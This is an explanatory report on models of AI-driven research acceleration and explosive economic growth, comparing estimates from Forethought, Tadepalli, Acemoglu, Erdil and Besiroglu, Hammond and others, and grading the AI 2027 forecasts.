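The parameter p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, and setting p = 1 gives the simpler formula. Forethought also lowers r by a fixed amount after each doubling, so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

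The simulation gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress would. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. The results change little if AI takes over research gradually, or if each new model takes time to train.

At the median settings, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. Forethought assumes that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to 11 days. After that, even if r did not decline, each doubling would take only about 3% less time than the last, and ten doublings would raise the pace by a further 41%.

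With r at 0.8 and no ceiling, software would double 19 times in the first year. That is almost five years of software progress at the recent pace. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so it is also 2.4 years of overall AI progress. Progress could therefore be very fast for a year even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep it accelerating.

The percentages apply only if AI fully automates research and people do not pause it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which METR asked, without that condition, whether the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave it 8%.

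Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says that its estimate of the distance to software's limits involves a lot of guesswork. The model sets the elasticity between labor and compute to exactly 1. If the elasticity were lower, experimental compute could limit even the initial speed-up.

### Capability and efficiency

Using a single measure of software efficiency implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, arguing that no number of first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

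Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. People have to do the rest. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited AI labor, research output cannot exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff could produce alone. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the maximum is about 6 times the human level when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%.

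An explosion requires both this maximum and the supply of AI labor to more than double each time cumulative research doubles. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that people still do hold back research. If only capability improves fast enough, the company has to spread limited AI labor over more tasks.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate returns for capability. Judging by the lengths of the tasks METR timed, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of horizon growth that comes from more compute, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Both are above 1, but when Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both exceed 1 in only 49% of cases. In another 37%, only efficiency falls short.

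Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion never occurs with the slowest fifth of the rates drawn, but occurs in 85% of cases with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it cannot be used to assess the bottleneck argument. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to research, which could make an explosion more likely.

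### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI progress would already keep accelerating if hardware and human staff stopped growing. They multiply the strengths of three links:

returns to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from more efficient algorithms

The loop sustains itself if the product of its three links exceeds 1. The model uses 1 for the first link and measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index rises about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, so the third link is 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

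Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. To meet the threshold, that increase would have to make research more than nine times as productive. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. Total research effort also rises by less than employees' productivity, because research needs compute as well.

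Different assumptions could reverse this result. If r were 1.8 instead of 1, which is within the published range for language models, the threshold would fall to about 9% per point and the reported gain would just reach it. If employees had become only twice as productive, r would have to be about 3.6 for the gain to reach the threshold.

The 9% figure is also an average over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight, the recent rate would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect of each point has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

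Even a loop that passes the threshold may do so only briefly. AI may be most useful for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and the gains from solving these can run out. If two steps each use half the compute needed to run a model, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost zero, total efficiency roughly doubles, but further work on that step adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI might speed up research on algorithms without improving as quickly at other kinds of work.

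The calculation leaves out revenue, which could strengthen the loop because companies can spend what they earn from better AI on more chips and data. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) give a general theory of such connected loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research.

Cunningham and colleagues explain that, in theory, growth can accelerate if all the loops together are strong enough, even if each is too weak alone. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the loops through chips and data have to contribute another 0.44 for the total to reach 1. These loops work more slowly than the software loop, because companies have to raise money and wait for new factories and power plants.

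### What AI companies measure

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, which speeds up its work, but AI cannot yet develop its own successor without people. Cunningham and colleagues collect several measures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published:

| Measure | Reported change | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about eightfold between 2024 and spring 2026 | Whether the code improved AI models |
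| Choices between research options | Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models of 2025 | How much better choices speed up progress |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI for coding | Up 100-fold in six months | The share itself |

Speeding up coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. If coding took up a third of researchers' time, making it instantaneous would make them only 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI's 100-fold increase could be from 0.1% to 10% of research compute or from 0.001% to 0.1%, which would affect progress very differently. The success rates OpenAI publishes for its agents on research tasks measure what the agents can finish, but not how much the results improve the next model.

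Anthropic's most detailed measure is in Favaro and Wright's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). They divided the company's research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. They published only overall shares, not the list of tasks or the individual ratings.

Those details would help test Tadepalli's estimate. In that model, capability returns depend on how fast the share of work that only people can do is shrinking. Tadepalli had to infer that rate from time horizons on METR's tasks instead of Anthropic's own tasks. Weighting by staff time also doesn't show how much each category contributes to better models.

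Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. To settle the dispute about bottlenecks, a company could give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, that would be evidence for a low elasticity and for a feedback loop that stalls without new hardware.

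## Forecasting AI's effect on economic growth

Progress in AI speeds up economic growth only to the extent that AI can take over people's work. Published forecasts of this effect differ about 300-fold. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add roughly a tenth of a percentage point a year to US growth over a decade. Other researchers think world output could one day grow by 30% a year or more, which they call explosive growth. At 30%, output would double every 2.6 years, compared with about every 23 years at today's 3%. The forecasts differ partly because Acemoglu considers the effect of AI much like today's over ten years, while the others consider AI that could replace people in most or all jobs.

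### Counting tasks and savings

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. If one part of the economy becomes slightly more efficient, total productivity rises by the saving in that part multiplied by its share of output. For AI, this gives

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* describes the figures behind a ten-year estimate of AI's economic effect. One study found that AI could affect about 20% of US job tasks. Another, on computer vision, found that companies could profitably automate 23% of the suitable tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggest that AI cuts labor costs by 27% on average, and labor accounts for 57% of the cost of these tasks, so the average saving per task is 15%. Multiplying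 that by the 4.6% of tasks gives an overall saving of about 0.7% for the whole decade.

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise productivity by 0.7% over ten years, but he thinks this may be too high because the experiments he drew on covered tasks that are easy to learn. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on the first draft of his paper, stresses that his estimate amounts to 0.07% a year and adds that ten times as much would be plausible. Total output would rise a little more than productivity, since companies also invest in new equipment. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes his range for output as 0.93% to 1.56% over ten years, depending on the size of the investment boom.

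The same formula can produce much larger estimates. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much AI models of different sizes helped consultants, data analysts and managers, and extrapolated to a productivity gain of 175%. It reached a total gain of 20% over ten years only because it also left out the 23% limit on what companies will automate. In addition, a worker who gets 175% more done saves 64% of the time per task, not 175%.

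| Inputs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.7% |
| Labor saving of 64% instead of 27% | 1.7% |
| Labor saving of 64%, and companies automate every suitable task | 7% |
| 175% entered as the saving, and companies automate every suitable task | 20% |

The third row matches the bank Goldman Sachs's forecast, which MIT Sloan reports as 7% of world output over ten years. How quickly companies adopt AI therefore matters more here than how much it helps each worker.

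Acemoglu's method has two larger limitations. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that it leaves out AI's effect on research, where even a modest change could double productivity growth. The method also relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds only for small improvements because large ones change how much people spend on each part of the economy. The estimate is a reasonable guide to a decade of gradual adoption, but not to an economy where AI does most of the work.

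### The long record of growth

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy compares two trends. Income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of acceleration. But growth in world output has sped up over the past 10,000 years. The annual growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If this pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within decades.

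Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) models how population and technology increase each other. Because everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, technology in the model improves at a rate proportional to population. Population keeps pace with technology, so it follows the hyperbola that von Foerster had fitted in 1960. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from each other after the last ice age. The larger regions, which could hold more people, had more advanced technology when Europeans reached them.

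Davidson dates the breakdown of this loop to around 1880 and, like Alexander, suggests that AI could restore it.

David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE, and it becomes infinite in 2047. Such a curve grows by p/(2047 − t) a year, where t is the current year and p is the exponent. For the textbook hyperbola, with p = 1, that is almost 5% in 2026 and 9% in 2036. Actual growth, at about 3%, is already too slow to match this curve and has not been accelerating. A lack of acceleration was also the first sign that von Foerster's formula was failing.

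In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divides the same history into hunting, farming and industry, three periods of roughly steady growth. Growth in each of the later two was about 100 times as fast as in the one before. Another such increase would make world output double within days or weeks. Steady growth since 1900 is consistent with this account, because growth within each period is roughly steady. But Hanson has only two transitions to generalize from, and the sequence provides no way to tell when another is coming.

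Davidson uses these fits only to argue that nobody should rule out another acceleration. In the survey he cites, every expert was at least 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But nobody had asked them about advanced AI or shown them the longer record. Davidson tentatively puts the probability of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. He also considers stagnation plausible, since slowing population growth will mean fewer new researchers.

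### Workers that companies can build

Companies can build more machines but not more people, so each additional machine has less labor to work with and adds less output. If AI can do the work of people, companies can expand both at once. Erdil and Besiroglu first calculate what this would do without any new technology. In their model, output grows by 30% a year or more if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

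where c is the cost of the hardware that does one person's work and s is the share of output that people save and invest. From 2023 hardware prices and an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, they put c at about $15,000. The economy would then have to invest 20% of its output, which many countries already do.

The share of output that must be invested is very sensitive to c, the cost of an AI worker. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, c is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Alternatively, if each AI worker also needed a $100,000 industrial robot, the required share would be 83%. Cheaper hardware would lower the share, and at the cited rate, hardware prices fall tenfold in about eight years.

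New ideas add a second effect. Twice as many workers and machines can produce about twice as much with existing technology, and the additional researchers also find improvements that everyone can use. Output therefore more than doubles, and growth accelerates. In the model of Erdil and Besiroglu, this happens if

r + d > 1

Here r is the returns to research for the whole economy's productivity, and d measures returns to scale, so that doubling all workers and machines multiplies output by 2^d. Estimates for the US by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply that r is about 0.32, so d has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. Software progress on fixed hardware needs returns to research above 1 to accelerate, but the threshold is lower for the whole economy because it also reinvests its output in more workers and machines.

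### When one input stays scarce

Suppose that output depends equally on cognitive and physical work, that each starts at 1, and that AI multiplies cognitive work by 10,000 while physical work stays the same. With C for cognitive work, P for physical work and σ for the elasticity of substitution,

output = (½C^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of C × P.

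| Elasticity | Rise in output | Yearly growth if this takes 20 years | Final share of income that goes to cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 3.5% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 100-fold | 26% | 50% |
| 2 | 2,550-fold | 48% | 99% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in cognitive work raises output 1.8-fold, and further increases add almost nothing. Doubling physical work after that would double output, whereas at an elasticity of 2 it would add less than 1%. A calculation like Acemoglu's, which keeps each part's share of the economy fixed, is exact only in the middle row, where the elasticity is 1.

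In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model an economy in which machines make some goods very cheap. People then spend a shrinking share of their income on those goods, and work that is essential but hard to improve comes to dominate the economy. Farming is the usual example of a sector whose share shrinks. According to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, farming has become so productive that further improvements hardly affect total output. The three economists show that growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly everything.

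Measured elasticities support this view. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labor in the US. They still expect large gains, because people whose jobs AI takes over can move to the remaining tasks, and AI may eventually do those too. If AI does its tasks at almost no cost and the elasticity is 0.5, output is proportional to 1/f², where f is the share of tasks that still need people. The table shows what happens if AI takes over another 1% of the original tasks each year.

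| Tasks that still need people | Output compared with the start | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2% |
| 50% | 4 times | 4% |
| 10% | 100 times | 23% |
| 5% | 400 times | 56% |

At this pace of automation, economic growth would take about 90 years to exceed 30% a year. If AI took over five times as many tasks each year, it would take less than 20 years. Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They therefore delay explosive growth but do not prevent it, unless some tasks always need people.

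In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use US history to estimate the delay before explosive growth. They find that for a given task, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. Automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, automation accounts for about half of past growth, and the estimated delay is 75 years. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) reports that output in Jones and Tonetti's projections is only 4% higher by 2040, or about 0.3% a year.

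Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, in which every machine improves as quickly as computer chips have, reaches 13% growth by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. The main dispute is about the pace of automation. Both sides can accept an elasticity below 1, but Jones and Tonetti infer the pace from machines that each did a few specific tasks. A general-purpose AI could take over many tasks at once, which has no historical precedent.

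Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and its capabilities to keep growing very quickly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

### Land, minerals and the time to build

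Physical work also needs land, energy and materials. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, so land use could rise about 67-fold. They estimate that energy use could rise about 1,000-fold. If the economy grew by 30% a year and used land no more efficiently than today, it would run out of land after 16 years. A shortage of land could therefore end explosive growth fairly soon but could not prevent it from starting.

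For minerals, the rate of extraction is a tighter limit than the size of the deposits. The world took more than a century to raise yearly copper production 40-fold. If demand for copper kept pace with 30% yearly economic growth, mining companies would have to repeat that increase in 14 years. Cheaper substitutes and recycling would reduce the need, as Julian Simon argued, but companies would have to develop those just as quickly.

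Forethought has estimated the speed of a possible "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. It would begin with AI directing human workers. Forethought expects this to raise physical output about tenfold, because individuals and organizations would perform better and more people would move into manual jobs. Robots would then gradually replace the workers.

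Forethought uses two methods to estimate how quickly robots could first double in number. First, US manufacturing produces about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of its equipment and buildings, so it would take about two years to reproduce them, and AI management might cut that to one year or less. Second, a humanoid robot that earned a productive worker's wage would pay for itself in about five months. Forethought raises this to about a year to allow for obstacles to expansion and for cheaper labor. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

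As companies build more robots, they learn to make them more cheaply. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the number of robots. Under the formula for hyperbolic growth, that number becomes infinite after 2 to 8 years if the first doubling takes one year, or after 12 to 46 years if it takes six. Forethought suggests a limit on the growth rate based on biology, where fruit flies can double in number within days and rats within about six weeks.

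The manufacturing figure is probably too favorable, because factories depend on mines, power stations and roads that belong to other industries. For the whole US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu's figures of $20 trillion of output and $70 trillion of capital imply that each dollar of capital produces 29 cents of output a year. Even if all output went into new capital and nothing wore out, capital would grow by only 29% a year. Explosive growth therefore requires AI workers to get more out of each machine than people do today.

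Construction time can also slow growth. Suppose that robots would double every year if new factories started work immediately. If each factory instead takes τ years to build, the continuous growth rate g satisfies g = ln 2 · e^(−gτ). A one-year delay cuts annual growth from 100% to 56%, and a four-year delay, about the time it takes to build a leading chip factory, cuts it to 29%. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years make little difference in their model. They also note that China's economy has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so explosive growth would need only twice the fastest pace on record.

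### Nine objections and their verdicts

Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth if AI can do most or all work. They use "unlikely" to mean a probability of 10% to 33%, and "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 10%.

| Objection | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | The gains tempt countries to opt out, and Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery secret |
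| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | The economy has room to grow dozens of times over |
| Automation is too slow | Unlikely | It should take 40 years at most, and the last tasks bring the largest gains |
| AI is too unreliable to use without people | Unlikely | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks, at a very low elasticity |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors were small, and agencies would adapt |
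| Research becomes too hard | Very unlikely | Cheap AI workers could be enough without new ideas |
| Customers prefer people | Very unlikely | Output still rises 8-fold if a quarter of tasks stay human |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labor in general |
| Physics sets limits | Very unlikely | The limits are too far away |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if such AI arrives, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. For each objection, they estimate a range for the probability that it succeeds. If the objections were independent, these ranges would put the chance that none succeeds between 9% and 57%. They argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, which raises that chance. For example, very capable AI would help people get around several bottlenecks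 at once.

Some of the verdicts are stronger than the reasons given for them. An 8-fold rise counts as explosive only if it happens within eight years. Over 20 years, it would mean growth of 11% a year, which would still be unprecedented for the world. The 40-year figure for automation also comes from estimates of computing needs, which are weak evidence of how long it takes to build robots or change laws.

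### Hammond's criticism of the models

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond argues that such models produce explosive growth too easily because they depend on a "knife-edge". Growth fades if returns to scale are slightly below 1, and output becomes infinite if they are slightly above it. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68 leaves a wide margin only if returns to research stay at 0.32. Hammond expects these to fall toward zero as the number of AI researchers multiplies. The threshold would then rise to 1, and more workers and machines could at best sustain steady growth.

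Davidson argues that the knife-edge objection also applies to models that predict steady exponential growth, because they too need a precise condition to hold, such as a population that keeps growing at a constant rate. The objection is therefore a reason to distrust long-run growth models in general, but not to expect 2% growth forever.

Hammond also doubts that increasing returns in one business lead to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria can use its profits to make pizza more efficiently, but customers eventually want hamburgers, which better pizza ovens don't help make. This is a good reason to expect a lower d than a single industry would suggest, though an AI that could work in any industry would weaken this argument.

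One objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that people have to buy what AI produces, and they have limited time to enjoy it. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Understanding AI that much of the growth would consist of better and newer goods rather than larger quantities. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively even if consumer spending did not.

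Hammond's own forecast relies on work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. In US data, that amount has changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after factories adopted electricity. If productivity is 100 and AI triples its yearly gain from 2 to 6, growth jumps from 2% to 6%. After 20 years, growth falls to 2.7% because the same gain is a smaller share of the total. Hammond therefore expects a dramatic but temporary acceleration, and finds sustained growth of 30% hard to imagine.

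### Five scenarios for 2050

In February 2026, the ecological economists O'Neill and colleagues used five other studies to project paths for world income per person. The last column of the table is based on the growth rates they chose.

| Scenario | Assumed growth per person | Income in 2050 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | 15% in 2027, then 30% a year | 490 times |
| Baseline AGI (AI that can do almost any intellectual task) | Rises steadily to 18% in 2045 | 15 times |
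| Widespread adoption, from Goldman Sachs | 2.74% for ten years, then 2.07% | 1.8 times |
| Modest growth, from Acemoglu | 2.19% | 1.7 times |
| Human extinction | Falls to zero in 2031 | none |

Growth at the 1950 to 2024 trend rate of 2.07% would also give a 1.7-fold increase. O'Neill and colleagues say the range is wide mostly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not.

They warn that explosive growth would be catastrophic for the environment. AI could make production more efficient, but lower costs usually lead people to produce and consume more, which economists call the rebound effect. But their growth paths do not include resource limits, so they cannot show whether environmental damage would stop the growth first.

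By a rough estimate, the first scenario needs about 360 times as much energy by 2050 if energy use per unit of output keeps falling by 1.2% a year, even with no rise in population. That is well above the 250-fold increase in waste heat that would warm the Earth by 3 °C. The scenario is possible only if efficiency improves much faster than before, solar panels supply most of the energy, or industry moves into space. The second scenario needs about 11 times as much energy, which is far below that limit.

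### What current data can distinguish

The best evidence so far comes from individual jobs. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews studies in which AI made writers and customer-support staff more productive, with the largest gains for the less skilled or less experienced. But Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found only small effects on earnings and recorded hours in the first years after workers adopted chatbots. The evidence on employment is conflicting, with gains found in Europe before chatbots and losses in parts of the US.

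Small effects are consistent with both Acemoglu's estimate and forecasts of a later acceleration. Companies often have to reorganize before they benefit from a new technology, and the costs of reorganizing appear in statistics before the benefits do. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the resulting dip and recovery in measured productivity a J-curve. The weak-link calculation also gives growth of only 2% to 4% a year until AI performs half of all tasks.

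Total output is currently an even worse test. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to raise their capital spending by about $310 billion in 2026, which is 0.26% of world output. Building data centers counts as output whether or not AI makes anyone more productive, so the construction boom alone could hide or exceed the yearly effect that Acemoglu predicts.

Ordinary fluctuations make small effects hard to detect even over a decade. If other causes move annual growth up or down by about 1.5 percentage points, a ten-year average is still uncertain by about half a point. That is several times Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect and almost as large as Goldman Sachs's. Growth of 15% or 30% would be obvious within a year or two. The intelligence-explosion scenario requires 15% growth in 2027, so it can be tested soon.

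To tell a long delay from a short one, economists would need to track how fast the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking, especially in physical work. They could also track the stock of robots. If it keeps taking six years to double, the loop behind the industrial explosion that Forethought describes has not begun.

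## Combining models and checking them against results

Economic data will take years to show which growth model is right. In the meantime, a forecaster who publishes a date should also say how far off it could be. Old forecasts of other technologies are a starting point for estimating that error, because their outcomes are known.

### The error of an extrapolated trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polyester and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each year in a record, using only the data up to that year, they averaged the last five yearly changes and extended that average up to 20 years ahead. This procedure, called hindcasting, produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

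In their basic model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the trend, plus a random shock of typical size σ, and later years do not undo the shock. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in estimating the trend, which grows with every year of the forecast and exceeds the first term once τ is larger than m.

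METR's record of time horizons since 2019 contains about seven yearly changes, so m = 7. For a forecast ten years ahead (τ = 10), the variance of the forecast error is 24.3σ², which gives a standard deviation of about 4.9σ. If the trend were known perfectly, the standard deviation would still be about 3.2σ.

| Years ahead | Standard deviation, basic formula | If shocks partly carry over |
|---|---|---|
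| 1 | 1.1σ | 1.1σ |
| 5 | 2.9σ | 3.8σ |
| 10 | 4.9σ | 6.5σ |
| 20 | 8.8σ | 11.7σ |

The last column uses Farmer and Lafond's correction, which lets part of each year's shock carry over into the next. They needed it to get a good fit because the actual squared errors were about twice what the basic formula gives. The table treats σ as known. Estimating it from seven changes widens the range by roughly another fifth.

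Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. For the fastest, σ was about three quarters of a year's improvement. If AI followed the same pattern, the ten-year forecast would have a standard deviation of nearly four years' worth of progress, or nearly five with the correction. This is only a rough guide because the study measured costs rather than capabilities, but it is based on thousands of past forecasts.

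### Why the formula understates a change of regime

The formula assumes that the underlying trend never changes. Suppose a quantity has grown fourfold a year with σ = 0.3. The standard deviation of a ten-year forecast is then a factor of about 4.4 in either direction. If growth stops after five years because power or chips run short, the quantity will be 1,000 times smaller than forecast, a miss of almost five standard deviations. Such a miss is practically impossible under the formula, even though the earlier data provide no evidence about whether growth will stop.

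Some of the 53 records contain such breaks, and Farmer and Lafond conclude that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But they selected the technologies by looking at their full cost records, which no forecaster could have done at the time. This excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Many of the chemical records also come from a book published in 1972, just before the oil shocks. A sample chosen this way makes trends look more durable than they are.

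### A mixture of three models

A forecaster can assign a probability to a change in the growth pattern. Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% weight to superexponential growth, which would bring advanced AI in 2029, 50% to exponential growth, which would bring it in 2034, and 20% to a plateau, which would prevent it altogether.

The cumulative probability of arrival reaches 30% in 2029 and 80% in 2034, so the median is 2034. The mixture has no mean because it includes the possibility of no arrival. Averaging only the two dates ignores the plateau and gives 2032, a year in which neither model predicts an arrival.

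| Weights (superexponential, exponential, plateau) | Median | Chance of never |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 2034 | 20% |
| 55%, 25%, 20% | 2029 | 20% |
| 30%, 25%, 45% | 2034 | 45% |

Moving 25 percentage points of weight from the exponential to the superexponential model makes the median five years earlier, even though no model's date changes. Moving them to the plateau model instead leaves the median unchanged, even though it more than doubles the chance that the forecast event never happens. A published median can therefore shift by years after a moderate change in the forecaster's views, or stay the same after a large one.

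The jump is this abrupt only because each model gives a single year. If the two dates had standard deviations of 1.5 and 3 years, the first shift would move the median from early 2033 to mid-2030.

Evidence should change the weights in proportion to how well each model predicted it. An observation that all three models predict equally well leaves the weights unchanged, however impressive it is. In this mixture, an observation slightly more than 2.3 times as likely under superexponential growth as under the other two models is enough to move the median to 2029. To interpret a median, readers therefore need the probabilities for several dates, including the probability that the event never happens.

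### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario included enough dated figures to be checked against results. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress on each measure with the progress they had predicted. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. By July, preliminary data had raised this estimate to about 75%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% figure by averaging the predictions by category. The mean of the individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern compute, which the two consider less informative about timing than capabilities are.

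Results also varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the scenario's timelines model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve first published, which the AI Futures Project had drawn incorrectly.

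Early results that match a superexponential curve are weak evidence for it, because most of the curve's growth comes late. The same central run predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. To reach three working weeks by December, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks.

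The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data center construction, while the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of the predicted level. Much of that shortfall arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, so the scenario's starting value was too high.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also converted the pace into dates. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75%, without that allowance, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. All these dates assume that one multiplier applies to the whole scenario, which is doubtful because the scenario's main claim is that progress will speed itself up.

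### The revision of November 2026

In November the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. METR's assessment of Anthropic had attributed perhaps 80% of the company's roughly twofold acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the team's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

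Barring a deliberate slowdown, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median forecast had been around 2030.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
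| Trend in research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Trend in productivity gains reported by staff | mid-2028 |

These methods are not independent, because most rely on data about Anthropic. METR's estimate influenced the team most. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and ruled out additional computing power as the explanation. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders cannot check it.

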